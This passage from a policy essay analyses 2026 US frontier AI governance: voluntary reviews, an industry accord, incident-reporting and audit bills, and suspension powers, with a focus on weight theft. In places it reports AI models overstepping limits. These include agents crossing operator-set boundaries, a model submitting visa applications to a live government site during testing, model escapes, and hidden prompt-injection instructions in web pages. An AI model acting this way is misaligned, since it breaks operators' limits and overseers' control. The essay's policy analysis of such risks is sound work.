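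Federal policy is closest to the fourth approach. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up the voluntary 30-day reviews mentioned earlier. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can also work with officials to choose which trusted partners get a model next, so that critical infrastructure operators can use it to find their own weaknesses first. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

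Early access could help defenders patch flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. It would do little against theft. The framework gives the government access to the model but does not cover how the developer guards it, and someone may already have copied the weights by the time officials examine the model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the test and decides which models meet it. Because the test is classified, outside experts can't catch its mistakes. The federation suggests giving part of the job to research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on developers for money. A second technical opinion seems worth a few days' delay, since the result determines which models the government asks to see.

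The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which opened 42 days later, on July 14. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that government and industry engineers use it to decide which flaws to fix first and to avoid duplicating work. Its partners include makers of open-source software, who are often volunteers without the time or money to secure their code. Companies don't have to report anything to Gold Eagle, and as of July, the main legal protections for those that share such information were due to expire on September 30 (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

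Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software that many organisations use. It doesn't collect reports of break-ins at AI developers or help developers share information about distillation. A bipartisan bill introduced in July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do more to counter distillation. Sen. Schiff's office (2026) says it would let developers share information about threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour.

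For distillation, allowing developers to share information may work nearly as well as requiring them to. Each developer wants to stop rivals from copying its model, so they all gain from combining what they know. A developer whose weights have been stolen has much less to gain from telling its competitors, so a legal duty to report would add more in that case.

The largest voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. CNA's *US administration officials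 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors or evaluators by the end of the month and said they would aim to have their board committees meet by January 31, 2027.

The accord mostly concerns what the models do, such as whether they break into other companies' computers. An auditor could give a developer a good report on this without checking whether a spy could copy the weights. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies don't have to publish the results.

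The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* argues that the commitments go little further than what the companies had already promised. It suggests that the planned regular meetings could matter more, because the companies might be able to discuss safety there with less fear of antitrust law. That fear is reasonable, since a lawsuit already accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

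The administration has since asked for reports as well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the administration's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. No federal AI law yet requires this disclosure. Three agencies also published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing, asking developers to keep logs that are hard to alter, find the root cause of each incident and share near misses.

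The guidance mainly covers AI agents that cross a boundary their operator set. It treats these incidents separately from ordinary cyberattacks and excludes actions primarily caused by an adversary, for example through hidden instructions in a web page. A developer could therefore follow the part of the guidance on these incidents closely and never report a theft by a foreign intelligence service, though the logs might still help catch a human spy.

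### A federal duty to report, and nothing else

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June that would require such a report. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a developer would have to tell the Commerce Department about any theft of a covered model's weights within seven days of discovering it, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have to report attempted thefts, but only if it reasonably thought they had a credible chance of success. This should exclude the routine intrusion attempts that California officials did not want reported to them.

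The bill would require developers to report what they knew about the attacker, how the attacker got in and which safeguards failed. California's law doesn't require these details. The bill also covers dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons, and incidents that only luck prevented. It doesn't mention distillation, though the Commerce Department could add it by regulation.

The bill does not require the department to warn other developers, but it lets officials share reports with other agencies and use them to prevent a risk to national security, so they could choose to send a warning. They must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If each of the ten had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the news, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent. Congress could reduce this risk by having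 officials tell most of the ten only that a theft had occurred. It could also add a deadline for warning other developers.

Hoefer writes that a candid report can show what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which helps others prevent the next incident but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. To address this, the bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The developer could still be liable if someone proved the case with other evidence.

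The bill also forbids any federal, state or local government from using the reported information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. This ban may be too broad. If a report revealed that spies had entered through an account with a weak password, and Commerce then proposed a password rule for all developers, the company that filed the report could argue that Commerce was using the report to regulate it. The bill should at least make clear that officials can use reports to write general rules.

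Penalties could reach $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a developer that hid a theft for 100 days after the deadline could owe $200 million. If disclosure cost it $10 million, as assumed earlier, reporting would be cheaper as long as the chance of exposure was above about 5 percent. The department could also demand records and sworn testimony to check whether a developer had failed to report something.

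The bill would not require better defences, however. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, sees this as an advantage, saying in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that the bill gives the government a view of dangerous abilities without dictating how companies innovate. That is a good argument for passing the bill quickly, but it does little to justify relying on reporting alone, because the first theft officials learn about might be of a model they particularly wanted to protect.

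LegiScan lists the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, with Moran as its only sponsor.

### What happened when the government acted

The government's conduct can discourage honest reports whatever the law promises. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, identified the models as Mythos and Fable and said the Commerce Department had used an export law because of their hacking abilities. He called this awkward. Congress wrote export laws to control who abroad may receive a technology, not to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

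Officials did not need a confidential report to know that the models were good at hacking, because Anthropic had already publicised the flaws that an early version of Mythos had found. They may also have had intelligence about particular attackers, but neither Lieu's criticism nor the Reuters report mentions any. The government later lifted the order.

The suspension could have given defenders about three more weeks to patch their systems while criminals couldn't open an account and use the models. It would not by itself have made the weights harder to steal, because they would still have been on Anthropic's computers behind the same defences.

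Other developers may have learned that they can lose money when the government knows what their models can do. Suppose (with invented figures) that a developer earns $1 billion a month from its best model, so a three-week suspension would cost it about $700 million. If it hid a dangerous ability and was exposed, it would face the same suspension plus a $200 million fine. It would still save money on average by staying quiet unless the chance of exposure was at least 78 percent.

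This calculation applies much better to reports of dangerous abilities than to reports of theft. Officials have less reason to suspend a stolen model, since the thief would keep a working copy. A developer might therefore become more guarded about its test results and still report a break-in. The protections in Moran's bill would not entirely solve this, because officials could still use a report to prevent a risk to national security, and the Commerce Department would presumably describe an export order as preventing such a risk.

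Anthropic itself kept disclosing problems. Hoefer recounts that in October it told the public and the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing. But the State Department might have discovered this embarrassing accident anyway. One company's behaviour after one order also can't show what its competitors have decided to leave out.

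A developer on bad terms with the White House could also worry that officials would treat its reports more harshly than a rival's. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Gold reports that the White House later used export controls on Anthropic, whereas it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model, though the two companies' models may have posed different risks.

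Clear rules for suspending a model would reduce that worry. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also appeal to the courts, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, says provisional orders could last about 45 days and final ones up to 90, with renewals. A suspension could therefore last much longer than the one in June, but a developer would know in advance what could lead to one and how to challenge it.

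### Audits, licences and the power to block a release

Several proposals combine reporting with outside checks and a power to stop a dangerous model. None was law as of December 4, 2026. The table's information on the three bills before Congress comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Status | Who checks the developer | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
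| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill by Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the company | Government can block release and limit how fast abilities grow |
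| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers in October | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge can suspend a model |
| California's recommendations | Published in November | Independent testers and verifiers | State can order an emergency shutdown |

The original FRONTIER Act had the clearest rule on theft. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) copied much of California's definition of a critical safety incident but left out the condition that unauthorised access to weights must cause death or injury. Any theft of a frontier model's weights would therefore have counted. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, developers would have had to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it.

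That text also required large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit would have checked whether a developer followed its own published policy, so a developer that promised only basic protection could have passed by providing it. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have needed a licensed organisation to judge whether their measures were adequate. Because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk included the storage of a model, that judgement should have covered protection against theft.

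Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues say that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and, like the other two bills in Congress, leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

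MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though its order disclaims any licensing requirement. SAFE would go further by having government evaluators test models before developers use them internally. The evaluators might then notice a dangerous ability while the weights were still new and most worth stealing, and they might hear about weak security from the staff they worked with. But each evaluator with access to sensitive systems would be another insider whom a foreign state could bribe, so most should be able to query the model but not copy it.

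A power to block releases mainly protects against misuse, since attackers can't open an account for a model that isn't sold. But it can make theft more attractive, because delaying a release lengthens the thief's head start. If a spy copies a model two months before its release, and open-weight models catch up 6.5 months after the release, the formula used earlier gives the spy a head start of 8.5 months over everyone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. If the government delays the release by three months, the head start grows to 11.5 months, assuming that open-weight models still take 6.5 months after the release to catch up. That assumption is partly realistic, because some open-weight developers train on the released model's answers. A government that blocks a model should therefore also require the developer to guard it better.

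Shutdown powers have a similar limit. Lieu and Moran have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Rep. Lieu's office says it would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. A shutdown could stop a model on its developer's servers from attacking other companies, but it couldn't stop a stolen copy running in a foreign intelligence service's data centre. The forensic records would help more against theft, because investigators need them to work out how the thief got in.

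Anthropic's draft would give the government the least freedom to act. Reuters reports that only a judge could suspend a model, and only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The law would also override certain state laws, including California's.

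These rules would have made the June order much harder to issue, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in them, although it says the draft reflects a framework it had already published. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. It would add little protection against spies, because the evaluators' 72-hour duty covers dangerous models, and the listed sources of risk do not include theft of weights.

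Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator might still go easy on a client to keep its business. The original FRONTIER Act would have dealt with this partly by revoking a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. This would have given verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

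California may get independent checks sooner. Governor Newsom has signed one law setting up a framework for organisations that verify AI safety and another creating a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations he released on November 18 would require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News. The announcement does not say whether the proposed wider incident reporting would include weight thefts that hurt nobody, a question legislators should settle explicitly.

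### Speed and trust, or coverage and enforcement

Voluntary arrangements can start sooner than legislation. Gold Eagle opened six weeks after the President ordered it, and the companies that signed the accord gave themselves about three months to hire auditors. Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days just to decide which models and developers it covers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

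Voluntary cooperation can also make it easier for engineers to talk to officials, because nobody has to decide first whether an event meets a legal definition. But developers know that the government used an export law when it wanted a model suspended, so a company that declines a voluntary review may reasonably expect the government to respond with more coercive measures.

The main weakness of voluntary agreements is that the companies that most need them can stay out. Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, and neither signed the accord. A less careful developer could sign no agreement at all and still hold model weights that a foreign state wants. A company that breaks the accord faces no fine, although Trump called it morally binding.

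Security standards could also prevent incidents that a reporting duty would only record. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames the recent escapes by AI models on faulty test environments and argues that cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented them. If that is right, a binding standard could have done more than any deadline for reporting the escapes. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime. Reports would help show whether companies were following a standard and whether attackers had found a way around it.

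Some members of the administration also want to check what companies report. Scott Kupor, vice chair of its AI task force, said officials would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors report to company boards and that the government be able to verify compliance. The most useful check against theft would be to let the NSA or CISA try to gain access to a developer's model weights. Developers could accept such tests voluntarily now, and a later law could require them.

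All the binding options need a capable regulator, and the obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is weak. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office to receive reports would cost $8 million a year, which would leave the centre about $2 million for inspecting developers and testing models.
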